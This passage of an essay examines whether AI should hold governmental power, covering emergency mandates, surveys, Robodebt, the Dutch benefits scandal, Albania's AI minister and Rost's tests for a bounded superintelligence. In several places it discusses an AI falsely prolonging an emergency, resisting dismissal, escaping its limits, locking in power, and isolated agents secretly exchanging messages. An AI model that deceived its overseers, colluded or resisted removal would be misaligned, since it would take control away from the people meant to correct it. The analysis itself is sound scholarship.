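Coeckelbergh's answer is more convincing about climate change, which leaves time for argument, than about a missile warning. But a missile warning is over within the hour, while a Green Leviathan would rule for generations. The nuclear danger that worries Macias has also lasted about eighty years. An AI that held power until that danger ended would be a standing government, and permission to act in an emergency would not be enough to justify it.

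Another problem is who decides that there is an emergency and when it is over. The German jurist Carl Schmitt wrote in 1922 that the sovereign is "he who decides on the exception". Many constitutions try to prevent one office from having that power alone. Late one evening in December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law. Within hours, 190 members of the National Assembly had got into the parliament building and voted unanimously to end it, and Yoon lifted it before dawn. The members could do this partly because they could judge for themselves that the country was not in the danger he claimed.

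Legislators under an AI government would probably depend on the AI to judge whether the emergency was over, because experience would tell them little. Suppose the annual risk of existential catastrophe were one in 550, which is Ord's estimate spread over a century, and the law let the AI rule until the risk fell to one in 10,000. The chance of a century without catastrophe is 83 per cent at the higher risk and 99 per cent at the lower, so even a hundred safe years would be weak evidence that the risk had fallen. A dishonest AI could therefore keep claiming that the emergency continued, and even an honest one might never be able to show that it had ended.

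A fixed end date doesn't depend on anyone's estimate, which is why emergency powers often have one. Roman dictators, for example, held office for at most six months. But legislatures can renew emergency powers. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and its parliament extended it six times. It ended two years later, once a new law had made several of the emergency powers permanent. Renewing an AI's powers would be even more tempting if it had prevented every catastrophe so far, because nobody would want to be responsible for the first one after its dismissal.

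### Whether people would accept it

Whether people would accept an AI government is a separate question from whether it would have a right to rule. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) focuses on acceptance, which he calls legitimacy in the sociological sense. He argues that even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a political crisis if people didn't regard its power as rightful. He compares such an AI to social media companies, which let far more people speak in public but still faced demands to know why a few firms should set the rules. Acceptance also affects safety, since a government that people reject has to rely more on force.

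Surveys differ widely on how many people would accept AI rule. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) used nationally representative samples from Britain and Japan. Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025) covers only likely American voters under 40. YouGov (2026) surveyed American adult citizens, and the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI* draws on a year of surveys around the world.

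| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickering and colleagues | 990 people in the UK and 2,117 in Japan, November 2024 | Support for "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions", from 1 (none) to 5 (complete) | Average of 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan |
| Pickering and colleagues | The same people | Support for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians", on the same scale | Average of 1.40 in the UK and 2.21 in Japan |
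| Rasmussen Reports | 1,496 likely US voters under 40, October–November 2025 | Taking power from most human lawmakers and letting an advanced AI "control the majority of public policy decisions" | 41% for, 49% against, 10% not sure |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Participants in its Global Dialogues | Whether AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives | 37% agreed |
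| YouGov | 1,099 US adult citizens, March–April 2026 | How much they trust AI to "make ethical decisions" | 5% a great deal, 18% a fair amount |

In the UK, nearly four in five people gave the lowest possible score to AI or robots making decisions in place of politicians, and almost half gave that score even to AI that helped members of parliament. The Rasmussen figure suggests much more support. Its respondents were young, but age probably explains only a little of the gap. In Pickering's British sample, a 25-year-old scored AI decision-making only about a quarter of a point higher than an otherwise similar 50-year-old.

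The wording probably explains more. Before asking its question, Rasmussen told people that AI had advanced significantly and that many Americans were unhappy with their officials and politicians, and it asked them to suppose that AI kept improving. Another question was about giving an AI control of all the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths from war. This is close to what Macias wants, and 35 per cent supported it while 56 per cent opposed it. The choice of verb can also matter. The World Economic Forum (2019) reported that a quarter of people in a European survey would prefer AI to politicians to "guide" decisions about governing their country, and "guide" could mean either advise or command.

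The Heartland Institute, which sponsored the Rasmussen survey, attributes the result to disillusionment with institutions (Rasmussen Reports, *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, 2025). Pickering's data don't fit that explanation well. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were more willing to let AI decide, and in the UK trust made no significant difference.

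The Collective Intelligence Project found that 58 per cent of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. But its question about better decisions measures whether people think AI would be the better expert, and someone can think so without wanting AI to be in charge. Macias expects an AI's impartiality to win it immense legitimacy, yet only 32 per cent of YouGov's respondents trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions.

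People are also cautious about decisions much smaller than war and peace. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026. The sample was not random, but the researchers weighted it to match the population. Fewer than one in ten would let AI make final decisions unsupervised on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for a medical procedure. More would let it assist with these decisions, for example 34 per cent for hiring and 26 per cent for parole. Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara's *Support for AI in Public Administration* (2026) similarly reports more support in Britain and Japan for AI in routine administration than in complex or discretionary decisions.

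In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich asked 572 people in Germany to judge different ways of making decisions in the European Union. In *Artificial Intelligence for Political Decision-Making in the European Union*, they report that respondents rated a combination of politicians and AI about as highly as politicians alone for its process and results, but not for citizens' influence. Respondents tended to see AI deciding alone as illegitimate. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a later study in which more than 60 per cent approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest. It also describes elections in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of 150,000 people, where a candidate ran as an "AI mayor". The candidate's support fell between elections, to 516 votes in 2022.

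Good performance may not be enough to keep people's approval. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, gave people in the UK short descriptions of human or AI systems handling taxes, welfare benefits or bail. Descriptions of AI that stressed efficiency raised trust in government but made people feel less in control. When people read that officials couldn't assess the AI's decisions, that the state couldn't easily stop using it, or that citizens couldn't challenge it, both trust and the sense of control fell sharply. These risks would be greater if AI ran the whole government than if it only handled taxes, so support might fall as people learned more about how it would work.

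Acceptance can also rise without any change in who holds power. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes an experiment with 181 people who faced decisions that went against their preferences. Those who used an interactive display of other people's experiences, collected by an AI interviewer, came away with more trust and saw the decisions as more legitimate. This may be a good way to help people live with losing a vote, but an AI government could use the same method to make people content with decisions they had no influence over.

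### Why approval in a survey is not consent

To consent to a ruler, people have to know roughly what they are agreeing to, be free to refuse, and do something that commits them. Telling a pollster that they would support rule by a future AI doesn't commit them to anything. Respondents also don't know which company would build it, whose values it would follow or whether anyone could remove it. Even if the 41 per cent in the Rasmussen survey had consented, they could not have consented for the 49 per cent who objected.

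A referendum would be better, because people would vote on a specific proposal after a public debate. But a referendum can also give a ruler the appearance of consent. In December 1851, Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte seized power in France, arrested his opponents, and then held a referendum to approve the coup. About 92 per cent of voters voted yes, according to the official count.

Even a fair referendum would have difficulty authorising a permanent handoff to AI. People who lose a democratic vote have a reason to accept the result, because they can try to reverse it next time. A vote for a permanent handoff would take away that chance. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that a person can't validly sell himself into slavery, because the reason for respecting his choice is his freedom, and the sale would end it. A majority that gave up self-government for ever would also give up the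 freedom of the minority and of future generations, who had no vote.

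## How an AI government could be held to account and removed

Bounded AI authority is meant to avoid the worst feature of a permanent handoff by letting people inspect what the system does and take its mandate away. Legislatures already control central banks and other expert bodies this way, with fair success, but governments have done much worse at controlling automated systems.

### Disclosure, justification and sanction

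Rost follows the Dutch scholar Mark Bovens in dividing accountability into open reasons, a duty to justify decisions, and consequences for poor performance. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a minister and a parliament, in which the forum can question the actor and pass judgement.

The Bank of England is accountable in all three ways. It discloses how each member of its rate-setting committee voted. It has to justify its decisions to a committee of MPs, and if inflation strays more than one percentage point from the 2 per cent target, the governor must write a public letter to the chancellor explaining why. Sanction is the weakest of the three, because ministers can't sack the governor over a bad forecast. They can, however, choose the next governor and change the target. Inflation reached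 11.1 per cent in October 2022, and the governor kept his job but had to write several letters explaining the miss. Liz Truss had promised to review the Bank's mandate when she campaigned that summer to become prime minister.

Rost points out that these parts work independently, so a central bank that explains its reasoning badly can still face hard questions and lose its leaders. But they all rely on legislators and their economists being able to tell when the bank has done badly, as anyone could in 2022 from the price of food.

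### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government let software work out who had been overpaid welfare benefits, under a scheme that became known as Robodebt. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight. The scheme raised debts by averaging the income in people's tax records, without evidence of how regularly they had earned it, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025).

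Suppose a student claimed benefits for 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing, then found a job and earned A$2,000 in each of the year's other 13. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would count A$1,000 of income in each fortnight she had claimed for, and she would get a demand for repayment even though she had reported everything correctly.

The Australian government unlawfully raised A$1.73 billion in debts against 433,000 people, according to Jones's *Fearful and forceless*. Some of them went without food and some killed themselves, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026).

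People could appeal their debts to a tribunal, and many won. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the tribunal's first tier rejected income averaging in numerous cases, yet the scheme continued. Each ruling settled only one person's debt. The first tier did not publish its decisions, and the government avoided taking the issue of income averaging to the higher tier, which published its decisions.

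It took years to establish who was responsible. The government reduced the debts to zero in 2020, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised, according to an overview by APRA (2024), the Australian financial regulator. A Royal Commission reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Australian Government's *Statement on the NACC's Operation Myrtleford report*. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people and found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled colleagues preparing a cabinet submission in 2015, and in 2017 the other misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government.

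Neither faces prosecution. Criminal courts can't use key admissions they made during the investigation, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford Investigation Report* (2026) concludes that the admissible evidence is insufficient. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* says it is unclear whether they will suffer anything beyond damage to their reputations.

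Taxpayers have borne most of the cost. The New Daily puts it at more than A$2.4 billion, which exceeds the unlawful debts. In June 2026 a court approved A$475 million in compensation, on top of about A$112 million that victims received in 2022. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments to people who asked for an individual assessment should start in mid-2028, nine years after the scheme ended.

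### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority delegated a narrower task, choosing whom to investigate. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of error. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of higher risk. An official then checked the highest-scoring applications without being told why they had scored high.

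People's later decisions caused most of the damage. The authority read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing signature, and it wrongly treated many parents as fraudsters. Some had to repay tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes. The government at first estimated about 26,000 victims and has since recognised more than 40,000.

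Parents could go to court, but until October 2019 the highest administrative court upheld the demands for full repayment. Two members of parliament and a few journalists did more than the courts to expose the scandal. A parliamentary inquiry called it an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month, although an election was already due in March. Rutte's party won that election, and he remained prime minister until 2024. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million, which moved money from one part of the state to another. Victims receive at least €30,000 each.

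### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI system called Diella as a minister for public procurement, the awarding of government contracts. According to Tirana Times' *Albania’s AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026), he argued that it would reduce corruption by limiting human discretion. Until then, Diella had been a virtual assistant on the government's website for public services. JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* repeats official figures of 972,000 interactions up to that September and 36,000 documents bearing its digital seal. These figures measure Diella's work as an assistant, so they are not evidence about corruption in tenders.

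Diella had less power than its title suggested. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down parts of the two presidential decrees that made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. According to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026), the court found that Diella is a platform for processing tender data, that it has no legal personality and cannot act independently, and that the decrees had not made it a cabinet member. The court added that technology can't create, extend or transfer a public power, that the official who holds the power stays responsible, and that institutions must be able to suspend such a system if someone may have tampered with its data.

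ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains that the court dismissed the case because the challenge fell outside its jurisdiction. The ruling therefore doesn't confirm that the appointment was constitutional. Two judges dissented, and 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports that they believe a minister has to be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility.

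So in law Diella is AI-assisted government with a ministerial title. A company that loses a tender can still complain to a procurement commission and then to the courts, and a human official has to answer. That protection would mean little if the official signed whatever the platform recommended. Diella's impartiality is also in doubt when the prime minister controls the system, and Rama added to the doubt by joking that Diella "is my daughter and she is very loyal to her father". The opposition lacked standing to bring a dispute over constitutional powers. In February 2026 the actor Anila Bisha sued to have Diella suspended, because she had agreed to lend her face and voice to the website's assistant but not to a minister.

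### What simple systems can teach

None of these systems resembles the AI that Macias wants to put in charge. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reports that the Royal Commission described Robodebt's automation as a set of business rules and called it "extremely rigid". A lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* says it was "not technically an AI system". A capable AI would probably have noticed that many people on benefits have irregular earnings, so Robodebt is weak evidence that advanced AI would make similar mistakes.

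It is stronger evidence about overseers. Any tribunal member could understand why income averaging was a mistake, and many did, but the scheme lasted four years because officials misled the people who were supposed to check it and no ruling stopped it for everyone. In the Netherlands, judges and officials could see how large the demands were but still thought the law required them. These forums knew enough to find the fault and failed to correct it. A forum that couldn't follow an AI's reasoning would have a harder task.

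### Rost's test of a bounded superintelligence

Rost asks whether people could govern an AI far more capable than themselves if they gave it only limited power. He defines such an arrangement by five conditions:

1. The AI far exceeds any human or human institution across many fields that matter for government.
2. A constitution limits it to a stated field, such as monitoring existential risk or checking that states comply with treaties.
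3. National and local governments keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve its role.
5. They must renew its authority periodically.

He also assumes that the AI at least tries to fulfil its mandate, because otherwise no constitution would help. He then applies six tests, all of which the arrangement must pass.

| Test | What it asks | The difficulty with a far more capable AI | Kind of failure |
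|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess the reasons for its decisions? | Its reasoning may be beyond human minds | Structural, needs new theory |
| Accountability | Can a forum inspect, question and punish it? | The forum may be unable to judge its work | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can humans correct it or shut it down? | It would have to accept limits it could overcome | Depends on technical progress |
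| Non-domination | Can the governed contest its decisions effectively? | Its superior ability is itself an unchecked power | Structural, needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | It would do better than they do at almost everything | Structural, better design might help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Everything depends on a single system | Structural, better design might help |

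Rost calls a failure structural if it follows from the gap in ability and would remain however well people built the system. He finds four such failures. He excludes the problems of accountability and corrigibility because research might solve them, though he admits this may be too optimistic about accountability.

The test of legitimacy depends on why people can't follow the AI. In 2016, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, at sentencing if they were warned about its limits. The company that made the program kept it a trade secret, so nobody outside could examine it, but a person could have understood it. Better research tools or a court order can overcome that kind of secrecy. Neither can help if people have full access to the reasoning but it is too complex for any of them to understand, which is what Rost expects of a superintelligence.

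Subsidiarity, the principle that power should stay at the lowest level able to use it well, would probably fail gradually. Suppose the AI that closes borders does this so well that parliament also gives it control of vaccine orders, and later of hospital admissions. During the next epidemic it exceeds its mandate and saves thousands of lives, and parliament approves this afterwards. Since disease affects schools, trade and policing, the AI could plausibly argue that these belong to its field too.

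Rost's result depends heavily on how he defines the AI, because he takes his tests from democratic theory and applies them to a system that he defines as beyond human comprehension. To the objection that this fixes the result in advance, he replies that existing institutions get mixed results on the same tests, and that central banks largely pass the test of accountability. This shows that the tests can be passed. A less capable AI, such as one only somewhat better than epidemiologists at predicting outbreaks, could do well on all six. His finding therefore supports limiting how capable a governing AI may be, as well as how much it may decide.

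### Why the checks would fail together

Rost's central claim is that all three tests depend on people's ability to assess the AI, so if people lose that ability, all three fail at the same time. Citizens need to understand an AI's reasons to judge its legitimacy, a parliament needs to evaluate its work to hold it accountable, and people need to know what is wrong with a decision to contest it effectively. In ordinary government, by contrast, an institution can be weak on one test and strong on the others.

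Having several overseers helps much less if they all rely on humans understanding the AI's decisions. Suppose a legislature, a court and an audit office each miss one serious abuse in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss the same abuse only once in 1,000 cases. But if all three can detect an abuse only when humans understand the AI's decision, and humans can't understand it in one case in ten, all three miss the abuse in those cases, a hundred times as often. Adding a fourth office that relies on the same understanding wouldn't improve the odds.

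The claim is convincing for decisions that people can judge only by the reasoning behind them, but less so where results are easy to see. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can still learn that a surgeon is bad by counting deaths. Rost accepts this and suggests restricting a governing AI to fields where people can judge it by outcomes, although he warns that a very capable system could also shape the measures used to judge it. Decisions about border closures might qualify, partly because other countries provide a comparison, but preventing nuclear war would not.

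### Whether AIs could check one another

Rost considers only a single AI, but he says that several with different goals might change the result. Having several would add resilience, because one system could take over if another failed. Rival AIs might also restore some of the understanding that overseers had lost.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had two copies of a language model argue for opposite answers to questions about a story. The human judges couldn't read the story, only the arguments and quotations that a program had verified. They chose correctly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when they had no help. They didn't need to know as much as the debaters, because each debater could win by exposing the other's errors. If two AIs disagreed about whether to close a border, ministers could likewise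 learn a lot from watching each criticise the other's forecast.

However, the debaters in this experiment were better informed than the judges but not vastly more intelligent, and every question had an answer in the text. An argument about the risk of war might depend on a question that no quotation could settle.

Rival AIs also need to make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had made them. Developers train their models on much the same text, so three AI inspectors might provide little more protection than one.

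The systems might also cooperate with each other against their overseers. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but they found a way to exchange messages. Governments could make collusion harder by using models from different developers, limiting contact between them and rewarding each for reporting the others' faults. They could also use an older, weaker model as an inspector if its long record gave them more reason to trust it. It would miss some things but be less able to deceive anyone.

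Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, object that if one AI reviews another, nobody has yet taken responsibility. Neither system can lose an election or go to prison. They are right about accountability, but the second system can still be useful. Accounting software can't be held responsible either, yet it helps auditors find fraud. AIs can similarly help a forum see and question what a governing AI does, provided that the forum's members are humans who can act on what they learn.

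### Rules borrowed from administrative law

Governments already delegate power to bodies that know more than their overseers and may drift from their purpose. In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) looks for lessons in American administrative law, which controls agencies such as environmental and financial regulators. He writes about using AI to help regulate AI, but most of the lessons would apply to any AI with public authority.

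The law on delegating power to agencies suggests keeping an AI's mandate narrow. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow and be very explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. A law that told an AI to protect public health would be far too broad. The fourteen-day limit and stated threshold in the border example would be much easier to enforce.

Courts also require agencies to give their true reasons and to consider all the evidence before them. A judge who knows little chemistry can still check whether a regulator ignored an important study or invented its explanation afterwards. Caputo hopes that researchers will eventually examine an AI's reasons more closely than anyone can examine an official's. Current models' explanations can be false, so for now a court would be wise to rely more on logs of an AI's data and calculations than on its explanations.

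The public can also help. American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, which gives the agencies information they might otherwise lack. Since there would be no time for this on the night of an outbreak, people could comment beforehand on the rule the AI would follow. Lorry drivers and hospital pharmacists might point out that a total closure would cut off insulin within a week.

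Caputo calls his analysis preliminary, and his examples are modest. For instance, an AI might propose the level of risk at which a company must test a new model, while an accountable person decides whether to accept the proposal. He suggests that humans may need to keep most of the control over designing rules for autonomous weapons.

Robodebt exposes a gap in this approach, because Australia already had a tribunal, an Ombudsman and a law that forbade what the government was doing. Case-by-case review is slow when software can repeat one mistake hundreds of thousands of times. Engin and colleagues add that some harms are visible only across many decisions, such as when a system slightly disadvantages one group in each of a million decisions that all look reasonable. It would also help if a tribunal's finding that a method is unlawful suspended the method for everyone until a higher court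 ruled, and if an independent office regularly checked the results for whole groups of people.

### Decisions that nobody should delegate

Zeynep Engin and David Hand argue that some decisions should stay with humans however good AI becomes at making them. Engin, Hand and colleagues call these the "non-delegable core". It covers decisions that involve fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They argue that a person must be present in the act of deciding, because only a person can take responsibility for the decision. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the result later isn't enough.

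On this account, better AI makes the problem worse, because officials have less reason to question a more reliable system.

Engin and colleagues consider the reply that humans who write the AI's rules are still the ones making the decisions. This is plausible for some machines. When a train passes a red signal, automatic brakes stop it without human approval, and the railway is responsible if they fail. But the engineers knew in advance exactly what the brakes should do, whereas the core contains decisions for which no earlier rule is adequate. Engin and colleagues also concede that software can be more consistent and easier to inspect than a bureaucracy, but they deny that this settles who is accountable for it.

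The criteria are very broad. Closing a border is coercive and restricts a basic right, so it would belong to the core, as would almost anything an AI might do to stop a war or an engineered epidemic. Accepting the whole principle would therefore rule out bounded AI authority in the fields where advocates most want it. Keeping a human in every such decision would sometimes lead to deaths, for example if the delay let a disease spread. A more moderate version would forbid delegating decisions that nobody can undo, such as launching a nuclear weapon, but would allow an AI to take temporary measures that lapse unless a minister confirms them within a day or two. Somebody would still be responsible, and urgent measures would not have to wait for the cabinet.

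Reserving decisions for humans achieves little if the humans approve whatever the AI recommends. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies disclose which decisions they reserve for people, how they make sure that those people form their own judgement, and every case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision anyway. Governments could adopt the same standard. They could also test whether officials exercise their own judgement by giving them some deliberately flawed recommendations, much as airports insert fake images of weapons into baggage scans to see whether staff notice.

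### Mandates that expire

Roman dictators had full authority for up to six months and a duty to preserve the existing constitution. In the traditional story, which Rost retells, Cincinnatus took the office in 458 BC, won the war in sixteen days and immediately resigned. A similar time limit is useful for AI because nobody has to prove that the system has done wrong. Its authority ends unless the legislature votes to continue it, so the AI is removed by default if legislators are too divided or confused to act.

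Rome's time limit on dictators worked while they depended on a society that expected them to step down and could punish them if they didn't. It failed against men with loyal armies. Sulla had himself made dictator without a time limit after his troops took Rome in 82 BC, though he later gave up the office. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC and held the office until he was assassinated.

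Governments could enforce an AI's time limit through technology as well as law. The digital keys that let it close border gates could stop working on a fixed date unless officials issued new ones. This would work only if the AI couldn't get keys another way. Rost sees three ways to keep a superintelligence within its limits. It could genuinely value being corrected, which requires solving alignment. Its design could make escape impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this for an AI that capable. Or it could be too weak to escape, but then it would hardly be the superintelligence people wanted. He also leaves open the possibility that the AI might decide for itself that keeping human trust is worth the constraint.

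Even an AI that accepted dismissal could become very hard to dismiss. When Cincinnatus gave up power, Rome still had magistrates who knew how to govern. If an AI had run epidemic control for twenty years, the officials who used to do it would have retired, and a legislature that let the AI's mandate lapse would have nobody to take over. Governments would need to keep trained staff and regularly practise working without the system. In 2015 the US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars, partly because an enemy might disable satellite positioning.

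Renewal also has to be a real choice. Suppose an AI government's mandate comes up for renewal every five years. If the legislature has a 10 per cent chance of refusing each time, the mandate has about a 12 per cent chance of lasting a century. If renewal becomes a formality and the chance of refusal falls to 1 per cent, the chance of lasting a century rises to about 82 per cent. The AI would then come close to holding permanent power under the same law.

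### Lock-in

Lock-in occurs when rulers, rules or values can no longer be changed. It can happen without anyone intending it. Engin and colleagues argue that a government which builds an algorithmic system deep into public infrastructure limits what later governments can practically do, although future citizens had no part in the choice. Replacing an ordinary computer system is already very expensive, and an AI government might also prevent its own replacement.

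Human rulers have never achieved complete lock-in, because they die, quarrel over succession and lose wars. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of these limits. Software can store an exact description of its goals, keep many copies and correct any that change by accident. They conclude that institutions run by AGI could pursue almost any set of goals for millions, and plausibly trillions, of years.

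The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replies that leaving humans in power can be irreversible too. Humans have kept harmful institutions going for very long periods. The blogger sees no obvious reason why letting AI govern for a while and then handing power back to humans should be riskier than letting humans govern first and then handing power to AI.

The reply is right that human rule isn't a safe default. A nuclear war or a lasting tyranny would also end humanity's chance to choose. A dictator who used AI to stay in power would lock in a government that was human only in name. These dangers are among the risks of waiting.

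But a human government that still answers to its citizens can hand over power next year if the case for AI improves. People can get power back from an AI government only if it is willing to return it or they can force it to, and a system with bad aims is the least likely to be willing. The blogger's historical examples also support both sides. Slavery lasted for thousands of years, but people eventually abolished it almost everywhere because no ruler could permanently stop them from changing their minds.

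Bentham's Bulldog accepts part of this and says that an early handoff should ideally be reversible, with a legal process like a constitutional convention that would let humans retake control. The blogger finds this promising partly because AI models, when asked, already seem more worried about lock-in than most people. But a model's statements about giving up power are poor evidence of what it would do once it had power. Legal processes can also go unused. The American constitution has allowed the states to demand a convention since 1789, but they have never managed to call one.

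A stricter design would make the first removal compulsory. The AI's first term would end on a fixed date however well it had done, and humans would govern without it for a year before they could reappoint it. Citizens would find out whether the system would give up power and whether their officials could still do the work, before the AI could become indispensable. The year without it would carry some risk, but if legislators thought that risk too great to accept, they would have to admit that they could no longer revoke the AI's mandate.

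## Human government with AI advice

The sixth premise in the case for AI government is that nothing milder would reduce existential risk enough. The obvious milder measure is to give human governments much better advice from AI and leave the decisions to them. This would avoid the danger of handing power to an AI and most of the dispute about an AI's right to rule. It would refute the premise if it left humanity safer than a handoff would, or kept the risk low until a handoff became much less dangerous.

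### Tools for existential security

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) is the main statement of this alternative. It calls rapid AI progress the greatest driver of existential risk today, but argues that some AI tools could help humanity through the danger. These include tools for forecasting, reaching agreements, and countering a specific threat, such as a new virus.

Forecasting tools are the most advanced, since the best AI systems already roughly match the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. Forethought suggests that a system with a strong record could bring rival governments' expectations closer together if both trusted it. That would help with mistaken beliefs, like the Soviet fears before Able Archer 83.

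Another proposal is to use AI for early warning of epidemics, and simple versions have existed for years. On 30 December 2019, HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, sent an alert about unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan. It rated the alert's importance at only three out of five, and most governments took weeks to respond seriously. A better system might have given a more urgent warning, but governments would still have had to act on it.

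AI could help states reach agreements by handling secrets they won't show each other. Suppose two nuclear powers would each reduce their arsenals to 1,000 warheads if the other did, but neither wants to look weak by saying so first. Each could tell a negotiating system the lowest number it would accept, and the system could reveal only whether a deal was possible. An AI arms inspector could examine a warhead and report whether it was genuine without revealing its design. In the arms game, inspectors who catch more violations can make restraint worthwhile, so AI inspection would address rivalry between states as well as ignorance. But both sides would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector, and Forethought proposes these tools without evidence that they would work.

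AI progress produces dangers as well as useful tools. Forethought proposes speeding up the useful applications, for example by collecting training data for them, so that defences arrive before the threats they are meant to stop. When AI is improving quickly, gaining even a few months could determine which comes first. A company or charity can speed up an application alone, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires agreement with others. Forethought thinks about 30 per cent of the people working on existential risk should already be speeding up useful applications.

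It also warns that some of the tools could help small groups gain and keep power. Tools for making binding commitments could start a race to extort concessions through credible threats, or lock in choices before humanity is wise enough to make them. It also suggests letting very reliable AI systems enforce parts of a treaty, which would go beyond advice and give them limited authority.

Advice would do much less about the other failures of human government. Castro already knew that a nuclear war would destroy Cuba, and California's officials knew that epidemics happen. But even partial success could help a lot. Suppose better advice halved the annual hazard from one in 550, Ord's estimate spread over a century, to one in 1,100. The risk over a century would fall from about 17 to 9 per cent. A handoff with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe would then be as dangerous as about 245 years of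 human government, even if the AI removed every other risk. If research reduced the danger of a handoff to 5 per cent, it would be as dangerous as about 56 years of human government.

AI advice may not halve the hazard, because Ord attributes more than half of his estimate to AI. Even if it did, a risk of one in 1,100 a year would still be far from existential security. Advice could allow more time to develop safer institutions or safer AI, but on these numbers it wouldn't end the acute risk period.

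### The Habermas Machine

Governments also need citizens to agree on what to sacrifice for safety. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), by Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, reports the best-known test of whether AI can help people reach such agreement. The researchers built an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and tested it with 5,734 people in the UK.

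In a typical session, five people each wrote a short private opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, and another predicted how each person would rank them. The system then used the predicted rankings to hold a simulated election and showed the group the leading statements. The participants ranked these and criticised the winner in writing, and the system used their criticisms to draft new versions for a second vote.

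To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to be the mediator. They trained the mediators and promised them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. The margin is modest, and the mediators weren't professionals, but the machine took seconds and the mediators took minutes.

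Participants' views also moved closer together. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions didn't converge. But views seemed to converge similarly when a human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the machine.

The mediator doesn't seem to have produced agreement by ignoring minorities, which averaged 29 per cent of a group. By the researchers' measure, minority opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. In a separate trial with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, while views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no evidence that bias in the machine's statements had caused such shifts.

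The Habermas Machine can't check facts, so if a group badly misjudges the risk of an engineered epidemic, its statement will be well written but repeat the mistake. A follow-up essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, warns that the model may predict preferences less accurately for people who don't write standard English, which would distort the simulated election. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in deliberation.

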